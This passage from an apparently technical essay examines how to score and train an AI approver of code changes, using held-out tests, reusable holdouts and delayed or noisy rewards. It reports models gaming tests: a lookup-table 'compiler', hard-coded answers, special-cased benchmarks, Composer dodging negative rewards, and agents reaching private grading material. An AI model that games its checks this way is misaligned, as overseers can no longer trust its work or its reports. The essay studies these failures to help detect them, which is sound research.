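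The shop can do better by using bisection to find the culprit. Bisection tests the version halfway through the sequence of changes, keeps the half that must contain the fault, and repeats. Ten changes need at most four tests, but in a large system each test can require rebuilding the whole system. In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of tests by about 26% on average by concentrating on the places in the history where past culprits had been. In the three large projects they studied, half of the culprits were in the most recent 0.69% of commits when the bug was reported.

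Bisection requires a test that reliably reproduces the fault, and a fault that persists once it has appeared. It identifies only the first change at which the failure occurs. That is usually enough, judging by Linux developers, who named a single culprit for 96% of the fixes in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*. But sometimes a failure requires two changes, as when one change stores refunds in cents and another, written at the same time, still reads them as euros. Bisection would attribute the failure to whichever change was merged second, even if its approver could not have seen the first.

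## Do held-out tests revealed afterwards give a better signal?

A shop that relies on production records has to wait for a fault to appear and then work out which change caused it. Held-out tests avoid most of this because the shop can run them on a single change as soon as the approver has decided.

### Two test suites from one specification

For the refund fix, the procedure would go like this:

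1. The shop writes a specification. It might require every refund to be correct to the nearest cent, whether the money goes back to one card or to several.
2. Somebody other than the proposer and the approver writes two suites of tests from it, and a trusted solution that passes both.
3. The proposer gets the specification and one of the suites, and submits a change.
4. The approver looks at the change and the visible results, and accepts or rejects. The shop records the decision.
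5. The shop runs the other suite on a clean copy of the codebase with only this change applied.
6. The approver gains for accepting a change that passes or rejecting one that fails, and loses for the opposite.

In the fifth step, the shop has to allow for a proposer that has edited the test files. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes how a small coding agent was trained, has a simple solution. The grading program discards the agent's edits to any file that the hidden tests will replace, then installs the hidden versions. It runs tests that should go from failing to passing, and also runs tests that passed before and should still pass, to catch regressions.

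Held-out test results can arrive within minutes, so discounting for delay hardly matters. Suppose the tests catch 90% of gamed changes and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones, and the penalty is still five times the reward. The approver then rejects a change once it puts the chance of gaming at 18%. The threshold was 64% with production evidence, a detection rate of 60% and *D* = 0.5. If 2% of changes are gamed, the most effort worth putting into reading a change rises from 0.01 to 0.07 times the reward for an approval.

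The shop also doesn't need to trace a failure to the change that caused it, because only one change separates the code that passed from the code that fails. The tests can still miss a fault that takes two changes to produce, like the clash between cents and euros. Held-out tests can also show that the approver rejected a sound change, which production can't do because the change never shipped.

An approver is still useful even if a shop can get these results quickly enough to block every change that fails. Both suites come from the same specification, so neither tests for anything the specification leaves out. An approver can also object to code that works but that nobody could maintain.

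### How far the two suites can disagree

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well agents do on held-out tests after working towards visible ones. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests.

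The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A held-out test would do both in one query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features in this way, and the reference solution passes both suites. The benchmark's measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

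In about 2,000 runs, the researchers paired coding agents with search programs that repeatedly prompted the agents for improvements and selected which version to build on. Nearly every combination came close to a perfect visible score, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three search programs. Weaker models had larger gaps but almost the same visible scores, so an approver who saw only the visible scores couldn't have told them apart from stronger models.

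The gap also grew with the size of the reference solution. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points and the body of the paper reports 27. The body specifies that this is growth in the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. The fit is loose, with code size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

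Applying these figures to a refund fix would be a mistake, because the fix is far smaller than any of the tasks. The large tasks, which include compilers and a kernel, also differ in kind from the small ones. Some of the test suites are small too. The SQL database task has 11 held-out tests, so each test changes its score by nine points.

In the most striking case, Codex produced a C "compiler" that only looked up answers in a 2,900-line table. It had built the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. In effect, the search program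 was an approver rewarded on the visible pass rate, and scoring it on the held-out tests would have reversed its choice.

### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", after the common term for exploiting a flawed measure of success. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a genuine solution that passes the visible tests should also pass the held-out ones. A positive gap would then show that the agent had gamed the tests.

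A failed held-out test shows that the code doesn't meet the specification, but not why. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, March 2026), a study of gaming, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary programming errors can produce the same result.

For example, suppose the refund function's old code always rounds down, and the visible and held-out suites have ten tests each. Every visible test refunds a single card, but four of the held-out tests split the refund between two cards.

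One proposer stores the ten visible amounts with their correct answers and calls the old code for everything else. Six of the held-out refunds happen to need rounding down, so the old code gets those right. Another proposer writes code that does round to the nearest cent, but rounds each card's share separately. A $10.01 refund split equally between two cards becomes $5.01 on each, one cent too much in total. This code fails the four split refunds and passes the rest.

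| Change | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40 points |
| Honest bug | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40 points |

Khalifa and colleagues give examples from one model, Qwen3-8B. Asked for a function that sums squares, it returned 6 for the list in one visible test, 14 for the list in the other and 0 for anything else. On another problem, it wrote a general method that mishandled overlapping time intervals, which none of the visible tests included. To tell such cases apart, the researchers had a language model read the code and look for copied test values or constants chosen to pass. Its labels agreed with people's fairly well (Cohen's kappa was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect).

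Gaming seems to explain much more of the gap between visible and held-out test results in some settings than in others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on contest problems and inspected the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Seven were gamed, three relied on shortcuts that worked for many inputs, and four were honest mistakes. But five of the seven gamed solutions were for nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. On the other 145 problems, only two of the nine solutions that failed just the held-out tests were gamed.

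Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found a higher share in a setting with more pressure to improve the score. Three frontier models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster on a few known configurations, with no instruction to game anything. Of the 53 programs that ran faster, 16 failed to carry the speed-up over to a held-out configuration. Gallego traced 11 of these failures to code that treated the measured configurations specially and was slow or wrong on others. Three more came from strategies that suited only the measured data, and in the last two the hardware left no room for improvement.

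SpecBench's own results also give reason to doubt its name for the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that the most common failure was building features that didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because of this failure, and they say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the benchmark's C compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for a different test suite. Its developers had never tuned it to SpecBench, so it can't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it failed to reject invalid programs, which the visible tests didn't cover. It passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs, about the same as on the visible suite. Zhao and colleagues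 count this as reward hacking too, because the developers had optimised against tests that also left out invalid programs, but that definition would cover any requirement a team forgot to test.

A small gap doesn't rule out gaming either. In three of Gabor and colleagues' cases, Claude Code's shortcut passed both suites. If a gamed refund change gives the right answer for 95% of ordinary refunds, it will pass ten randomly chosen held-out tests 60% of the time. A larger suite is much more likely to catch it, since the same change would pass 93 such tests less than 1% of the time.

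### What to do with a failed held-out test

The shop wants neither the hard-coded answers nor the overpaid refunds, so the cause of a failure may not matter much for the approver's score. But a reader would notice a table of ten stored answers in seconds and could easily miss the rounding of split refunds. If both failures lower the score equally, the approver has a reason to reject difficult changes as well as gamed ones.

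The cause matters more if the shop wants to penalise the proposer for cheating, or to report how much gaming its approver catches, because somebody then has to read the code. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it passed the weak evaluator, failed the strict one and contained one of three known tricks. That rule is reliable but misses new tricks. A language model can look for a wider range of them. In Gabor and colleagues' study, the best AI judges made no errors on the problems with sound tests, and held-out tests added little. However, the study contained only 12 cases of gaming or shortcuts, and contest solutions are much shorter than most software.

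Tests can also catch gaming directly if they are designed to. For example, only a cheating solution could pass the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and recorded whether an agent used them. Both methods measure an agent's willingness to cheat, but the shop can't use either to tell whether an ordinary refund change is gamed.

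### How repeated scoring leaks the tests

If the shop uses a held-out suite once and then discards it, there is nothing left to leak. But good tests take work to write, so the shop will want to reuse them on a second attempt at the same fix, on later changes to the refund code, or repeatedly in training a model. Each score then gives the approver a little information about the tests, and some of that information reaches the proposer through the approver's rejections, even if the proposer never sees a score.

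The usual confidence intervals assume that nobody used earlier results on the same data to choose what to test. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that these intervals fail under repeated use because the choice is no longer independent of the data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out test can badly overstate accuracy when the held-out data was also used to build the classifier. They generated 20,000 random records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to them, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst trained on half the records and held out the rest. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, because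 checking attributes one by one against those records was enough to fit the classifier to their noise.

Their remedy is a "reusable holdout", which puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The algorithm compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out result with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. The number of comparisons it can make grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of large differences grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

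In the refund shop, the visible tests would correspond to the training data. Confirming that a change passed both suites would use almost none of the held-out tests' budget. But the approver needs to hear about changes that pass one suite and fail the other, and reporting each of those uses up some of the budget. More gaming would therefore exhaust the held-out tests sooner.

The size of the suite sets how much the shop can safely reveal. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound that depends on how many different histories of feedback are possible. If the shop has given *k* yes-or-no answers about a suite of *n* tests, then with 95% confidence the measured pass rate is within

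√((*k* × ln 2 + ln 40) / (2*n*))

of the true one, meaning the rate on all the tests the shop could have drawn from the same source. The table gives the margin in percentage points for a suite of SpecBench's average size and for a data set of 5,000 examples, the smallest size that Bertran and colleagues used for validation.

| Yes-or-no answers given | 93 tests | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1.9 |
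| 10 | 24 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 45 | 6.2 |

After 50 answers, the guarantee for the small suite is nearly worthless. This is a worst case, and whether it is realistic depends on what the proposer can do. Gallego proves that score inflation can reach this order of magnitude if programs can recognise individual test cases and behave differently on them, which takes only a few lines of code.

### What happened on leaderboards

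Machine-learning competitions have tested this on a large scale. On Kaggle, a site that hosts them, entrants usually see their scores on one part of the hidden data during the contest. At the end, the organisers rank everyone on a separate, private part. An entrant who has overfitted to the public scores should drop in the private ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm to limit overfitting to a leaderboard's held-out data and tried it on real Kaggle submissions. The algorithm reports a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. It protects large data sets better than small ones. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that can severely overfit even this leaderboard when the held-out sample is small.

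Entrants have overfitted much less than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of leaderboards by Roelofs and colleagues as evidence that gains on reused data mostly carry over to fresh data. Bertran and colleagues also found this in their own experiments, where Claude agents built models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents told only whether each model had beaten their best so far did at least as well as agents given the full score. Their explanation is that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a particular data set.

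The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

A similar accident happened in Gallego's study. Three of the task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration, and four of the winning programs had a special branch for it. All four passed the held-out check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, the special branches disappeared.

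In ordinary use, scores probably reveal information about the held-out tests slowly, but direct access to the tests can make them useless at once. Keeping the tests out of the proposer's instructions may not be enough, since AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached private grading material in July 2026. The leaderboard results are only partly reassuring for software, because most test suites have dozens of tests rather than thousands of examples.

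### When to replace the tests

The shop should replace held-out tests immediately if the proposer or the approver may have seen them. Otherwise it can set a limit in advance, as Thresholdout does, and retire a suite after it has revealed that many failures. For a suite of 93 tests, the worst-case bound would allow very few. A less wasteful approach is to write a few new tests from time to time and run them on recent changes. If those changes pass the old held-out tests noticeably more often than the new ones, the old tests no longer give a reliable signal.

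Some held-out tests stay useful longer than others. Gallego recommends varying something whose values a proposer can't list in advance. If the shop supports three currencies, a proposer can guess that the held-out tests cover all three and write special code for each. It can't do that for refund amounts if the shop draws new ones at random for every run and checks the answers against its trusted solution. The proposer might still learn which kinds of refund the tests include, such as split refunds, but it would have to handle them correctly to pass.

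Retired tests can go into the visible suite, where they may help the proposer write better code. Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, apparently because the agent could see what it had to fix. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

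## How do delay, noise and reversal affect an approver trained by reinforcement learning?

Held-out tests can score an approver within minutes, but some faults only appear in production weeks later. Delay affected the loan officers by making them wait for their pay, but it affects a model in training through the training procedure: how heavily the procedure discounts late rewards, whether it can use a reward that arrives after the decision, and how much the model has changed by then.

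### Where a late reward gets lost

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor sets how much a later reward counts. If the refund shop approves 20 changes per working day, a three-week outcome window spans 300 decisions. A discount factor of 0.99 per decision would shrink the penalty for a bad approval to 5% of its original size. In the shop's starting case, the expected penalty for approving a gamed change would then be about 0.15, compared with an immediate reward of 1. The model would therefore learn to approve changes even when it could detect that they were gamed.

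The developer can prevent this by attaching each outcome directly to the decision behind it, with no discount. That suits language models, because their training usually treats a whole response as one decision with one reward, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?*

Training also proceeds in episodes, in each of which the approver reads a change and gives a verdict, and the training program scores it. An outcome that arrives three weeks later falls outside the episode, so the program has to store the decision and score it later. Systems that train models to forecast real events already do this. *FutureWorld* (2026) records each question, the model's searches and its probability estimate, and fills in the reward once the outcome is known. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains models on events such as elections and court decisions, reports substantially more accurate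 forecasts than those of strong pretrained models.

By the time a reward arrives, later updates have changed the model that made the decision, so the reward describes a choice that the current model might not make. Developers call such data stale. *GAC* (2026) measured how stale data affects GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. At a staleness of 16 (roughly, data from a model 16 updates behind), even two methods designed for stale data scored 4 to 5 points below training on fresh data, on reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. At 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed. The paper's own correction almost closed the gap at 16 and kept training stable at 32.

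Developers often limit the age of their training data instead. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how a tight limit can force parts of the training system to wait. If a developer updates its approver several times a day, a limit of a few dozen updates would exclude every three-week-old outcome.

An approver can avoid much of this problem because a change's known outcome can be used to score a new verdict on the same change. Suppose an old version of the model approved a refund change that turned out to be faulty. The developer can show the current version that change without revealing the outcome, then score its verdict immediately. Cole and colleagues did much the same when they gave loan officers old applications. The method works only for approved changes, since rejected ones have no production record.

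The main problem with delay for a trained approver is probably that its knowledge of the proposer stays out of date. The approver learns to recognise the gaming of three weeks ago, but a proposer in training may have moved on to something else.

### Learning while outcomes are outstanding

Theorists have calculated how much delay harms learning in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

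Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that delay multiplies the regret if an adversary can choose the rewards, but only adds to it if each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution. The added regret is proportional to the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. With fixed distributions, late evidence is as good as prompt evidence, so the learner loses only what it could have gained by knowing sooner.

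Their algorithm for the adversarial case runs several copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy waits for the outcome of one decision before making another, and the algorithm creates a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting. With 300 outcomes outstanding, the shop would need 301 copies, each learning from about one decision in 301. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, as is typical, the guaranteed limit on regret grows by a factor of √301, or about 17.

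The shop's approver could be in either situation. A proposer with frozen weights games the tests in much the same way from month to month, so the delay leads to a few hundred uninformed decisions only once. A proposer that keeps learning from the approver's verdicts is closer to an adversary, and the delay leads to more uninformed decisions each time the proposer changes its methods. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the additive result mostly holds for tasks with long sequences of decisions too.

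These results assume that failures and successes take equally long to appear, which is rarely true in software. Suppose the shop approves 100 changes in one week. Six fail within a few days, while the other 94 count as clean only when the window closes. After a week, every outcome on record is bad, and a training program that used each outcome as it arrived would teach the model that approving always fails. Treating the pending changes as clean would cause the opposite error.

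Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) analyse this bias in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the added regret depends on how long it takes for half of the outcomes to arrive, so it doesn't matter much if some never do. If the two are related, the learner has to wait for nearly all of them. For options whose average rewards differ by 0.1, the guarantee depends on the time by which 97.5% of outcomes have arrived. Han (2026) shows in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* that a learner can manage without any outcomes from the best option, as long as outcomes from the worse ones arrive. The shop's simplest remedy is to wait until the window has closed for every approval in a batch before using any of their outcomes.

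### When outcomes arrive pooled

Sometimes the shop knows only a total, such as the number of refund complaints per week, and can't match complaints to approvals. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that receives only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round. If the learner is given the average delay, its regret is almost as low as that of a learner that can match every reward to a decision.

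The learner does this by repeating one action long enough that most of the incoming rewards must come from it. It also discards the rewards from a buffer period before starting the next phase of comparisons. An approver using this method would have to approve everything for weeks and then reject everything for weeks. No organization would allow that, and the totals still wouldn't show which changes deserved rejection.

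The method is more useful for comparing two versions of an approver. The shop could run one version for a month, ignore the complaints that arrive during a changeover period, and then run the other. This assumes that conditions stay the same. In the adversarial case, pooling multiplies the regret by the square root of the delay, according to a 2018 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, cited by Lancewicki and colleagues. To train an approver on individual verdicts, a shop needs to trace faults to particular changes.

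### Taking back a reward that has changed the weights

Giving a model an equal negative reward later does not fully undo an earlier training reward, as a small calculation shows. Let a model's tendency to approve one kind of change be a single number *z*, so that it approves with probability *P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). With a learning rate of 1, a basic training update after an approval moves *z* by the reward times (1 − *P*).

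When *z* = 0, the model approves half the time, and a reward of 1 for approving raises *z* to 0.5. An immediate reward of −1 then lowers *z* by only 0.38, because approvals move *z* less as the model becomes more likely to approve. If the penalty instead arrives after other rewards have raised the approval probability to 88%, it lowers *z* by 0.12, about a quarter of the original increase. A real model has billions of weights, so the late penalty will also affect its verdicts on other changes.

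GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so changing one answer's reward afterwards also changes the scores that all the others should have received.

The developer has three better options, which the table compares with the simple penalty.

| Method | Influence of the undeserved reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Later penalty | Partly reversed | One more update |
| Hold the decision out of training until the window closes | Never enters the weights | The model learns nothing from the decision for three weeks |
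| Train again with the corrected reward | Gone, if training restarts from before the decision | Repeats all the training since then |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Gone | Loses everything the model has learned since then |

Holding decisions out of training seems the best default, because computing power can't undo what a wrong update has already taught the proposer. The approver may repeat the same mistake for three weeks, but it would also do so if the shop rewarded each approval immediately.

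Retraining makes more sense when the scoring rule was wrong, for example because it rewarded approvals that passed a faulty test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected the rewards in three simulated tasks (traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response) and trained new models from scratch, which performed almost as well as possible. In the glucose task, however, performance worsened when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair, so a corrected reward can still contain faults that only longer training exposes.

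Returning to a checkpoint is too drastic a response to a single bad outcome. In the earlier example with 2% of changes gamed, the shop recorded bad outcomes for 61 of 1,000 approvals, which is more than one per working day. If it went back three weeks for each one, the model would never advance. A checkpoint is useful if the developer discovers that the model has learned a serious exploit but can't tell which rewards caused it.

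### How noise weakens the signal

A model learns to reject gamed changes only if approving them earns less, on average, than approving sound ones. Since each recorded bad outcome costs *C*, the average gap between the two is

*C* × (*d* − *f*)

With *C* = 1, the gap is 0.55 when *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05. If detection falls to 0.3 and false blame rises to 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.10. The amount of data needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the smaller gap takes about 30 times (5.5²) as much. The outcomes also vary more, which raises the figure to 39. By the statistical standards used earlier to compare two approvers, about eight approvals of each kind would reveal the larger gap, and about 290 the smaller one. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it increases the random variation in the same proportion as the gap.

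Rad and colleagues studied how such noise affects GRPO. They measure a checker's quality by *J*, the share of good answers it rewards minus the share of bad answers it rewards. For the shop's approver, *J* equals *d* − *f*. When *J* is positive, noise slows training, but the model eventually reaches the same result as with perfect rewards. When *J* is zero the model drifts, and when *J* is negative it gets steadily worse. They confirmed the change of direction at zero by using artificially corrupted rewards to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python.

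In their theory, training time is proportional to 1/*J*, so the noisier record would take 5.5 times as many steps, rather than 30 times. The theory gives the smaller figure because it assumes that each update averages over enough examples to remove luck. A shop with a few hundred outcomes per window can't do that, so 30 is the better guide.

GRPO can only strengthen or weaken behaviour that the model already shows, so a model that never rejects anything can't learn to reject from its own verdicts, however good the records are.

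Random blame that falls equally on all changes can't make *J* negative, because it raises *d* along with *f*. Learning reverses only if sound changes have more recorded failures than gamed ones. This could happen if the shop counted every later edit to the same files as a fault. A sound redesign that touches twenty files might then be charged with more faults than a gamed fix to one file that nobody edits again.

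Experiments with realistic amounts of training are broadly consistent with the theory. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed a share of the test results. Average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training with up to 20% of results reversed and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is large because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the true loss could be nearly 3 points.

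Reversing a share *r* of results gives *J* = 1 − 2*r*. The shop's starting case, with *J* = 0.55, therefore corresponds to about 22% noise, where Plesner and colleagues saw little harm. The noisier record, with *J* = 0.10, corresponds to 45%, where they saw a lot.

The pattern of the errors also mattered. In some runs, Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for all of the model's attempts at a problem together, and in others they reversed them separately for each attempt. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when results were reversed together and 0.864 when they were reversed separately, compared with 0.900 for clean training. An approver's records resemble the runs with results reversed together, since every approval of the same change receives the same outcome. But the experiment used new errors each time a problem came up again, whereas a wrong production record stays wrong until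 somebody corrects it, so training on it again would repeat the error.

Other estimates of the tolerance vary. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 40% random errors did little harm to training. It also cites *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which found more harm but reversed it with a mathematical correction. That study used a small language model to recheck rejected answers and estimate how often its checker had wrongly rejected one. The shop could similarly investigate a sample of its bad outcomes to estimate *f*.

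This kind of correction can fix the average but can't add information. The shop could subtract *f* from each outcome (1 for bad, 0 for clean) and divide by *d* − *f*, which makes the average 1 for gamed changes and 0 for sound ones. In the noisier case, each bad outcome would then count as 8 and each clean one as −2. These scores vary far more than the raw outcomes, so the shop still needs the extra data.

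### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that was accurate except for one deliberate flaw. When the checker failed correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually performed about as well as models trained with clean rewards. When it passed bad answers, the models stopped improving too early or collapsed.

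The result depended on which wrong answers the checker accepted. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word but continued to reason mostly correctly, and their accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an error-free checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models began writing code and making up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict either outcome, because the errors were rare until the models learned to cause them.

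For an approver, a gamed change that never produces a recorded failure is the equivalent of wrongly passing a bad answer. Suppose the shop detects 60% of gamed changes overall because it catches every crash but no rounding error of less than a cent. For changes with such rounding errors, *d* is at most the ordinary false-blame rate. An approver that can recognise these changes has no reason to reject them, and if they are blamed less often than sound changes, it learns to prefer them. The 60% average hides this, so the shop should estimate *d* separately for each kind of fault.

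Penalising only what the shop detects can push an approver towards exploits that go undetected. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained models in settings where a monitor could detect some exploits but not others. When training penalised the detected exploits, the models settled on a high rate of undetectable ones.

A model in training may also learn to exploit flaws in a model that judges it. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, and did one run with each of two judges. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That looks like a model learning to satisfy the judge instead of the tests, although two runs can't establish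 the cause.

### Composer, a model trained on its users' reactions

The best-documented commercial example of training on production outcomes is Composer, a coding model in the Cursor editor. Composer proposes changes but does not approve them, so it illustrates only the training method. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs evaluations on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

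In a comparison run on live users, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no margins of error. The first two measures resemble the reactions that such training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that it takes large batches to see progress. Because each of their training cycles takes about five hours, nearly all of the data comes from the version being trained. They expect that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A three-week outcome window would span about 100 of those cycles. Volume is an even bigger obstacle for a single company like the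 refund shop, which gets 300 outcomes in that time. A supplier that pools outcomes from many customers is much more likely to have enough.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Similarly, if the shop permanently drops approvals with unclear outcomes from training, its approver may learn to favour changes whose outcomes nobody can determine.

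In the other exploit, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The equivalent for an approver would be rejecting too many changes.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in production than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for failures people can see quickly, but at the time Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a refund function that is wrong only for unusual amounts could easily look fine for that long. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would judge finished work. Composer's future training may therefore provide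 more evidence about slow outcomes than its results so far.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of delayed or reversed rewards on a model that approves changes. The closest case is a bug-finding model from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Feedback from production showed that the model kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. It had no efficient tool for this, so Cognition built one, added it to the product and the training environment, and retrained the model. A penalty for each false alarm might only have taught the model to report fewer bugs, because it would still have lacked an efficient way to check them.

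### Threats and promises in a prompt

Promising consequences in the prompt seems to have little effect, though a team that can't retrain its approver might try it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, to find out what each model preferred. They then gave each model writing tasks, including reports on software incidents, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition.

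Other models compared the results without seeing which outcome had been promised. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well raised its win rate to 76.8%, and attaching a harmful outcome lowered it to 40.5%. The models were therefore responding to the prompt, but not to their own stated preferences.

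Two other experiments suggest the same. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), incentives stated only in the prompt had no effect on behaviour in any of the four tasks where the researchers tried them. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) promised OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b praise either for caution or for confidence. The model hedged more when promised praise for caution. It also gave 19 correct answers out of 24 instead of 16 at the higher of two reasoning settings, but its accuracy was the same at the lower setting.

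Threats have unpredictable effects on a model's accuracy. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable benefit from threats or offers to tip in a study of older models, but accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. An email threatening to shut the model down made some Gemini models perform worse because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

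*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant experiment for approvers, tested three models as safety judges. Some prompts mentioned that the model under review would be retrained or shut down if it scored badly, or released to millions of users if it scored well. In 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, material and consequence, the share of responses that the judge flagged as unsafe fell or stayed the same. In the largest drop, the share of subtly harmful responses that one judge flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

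Some of this leniency was an improvement, since one judge's false alarms on safe responses also fell from 10% to about 7%. But telling an approver that a rejection will get the proposer retrained may reduce justified rejections. Gupta and colleagues didn't test consequences for the judge itself.

Lijo's reviewer, by contrast, responded to the costs and error rates in its prompt, which it could use to work out whether checking was worthwhile. For an approver that a shop can't retrain, accurate figures like these are probably more useful than a promise or a threat.

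## Does scoring only approved changes make approvers reject too much?

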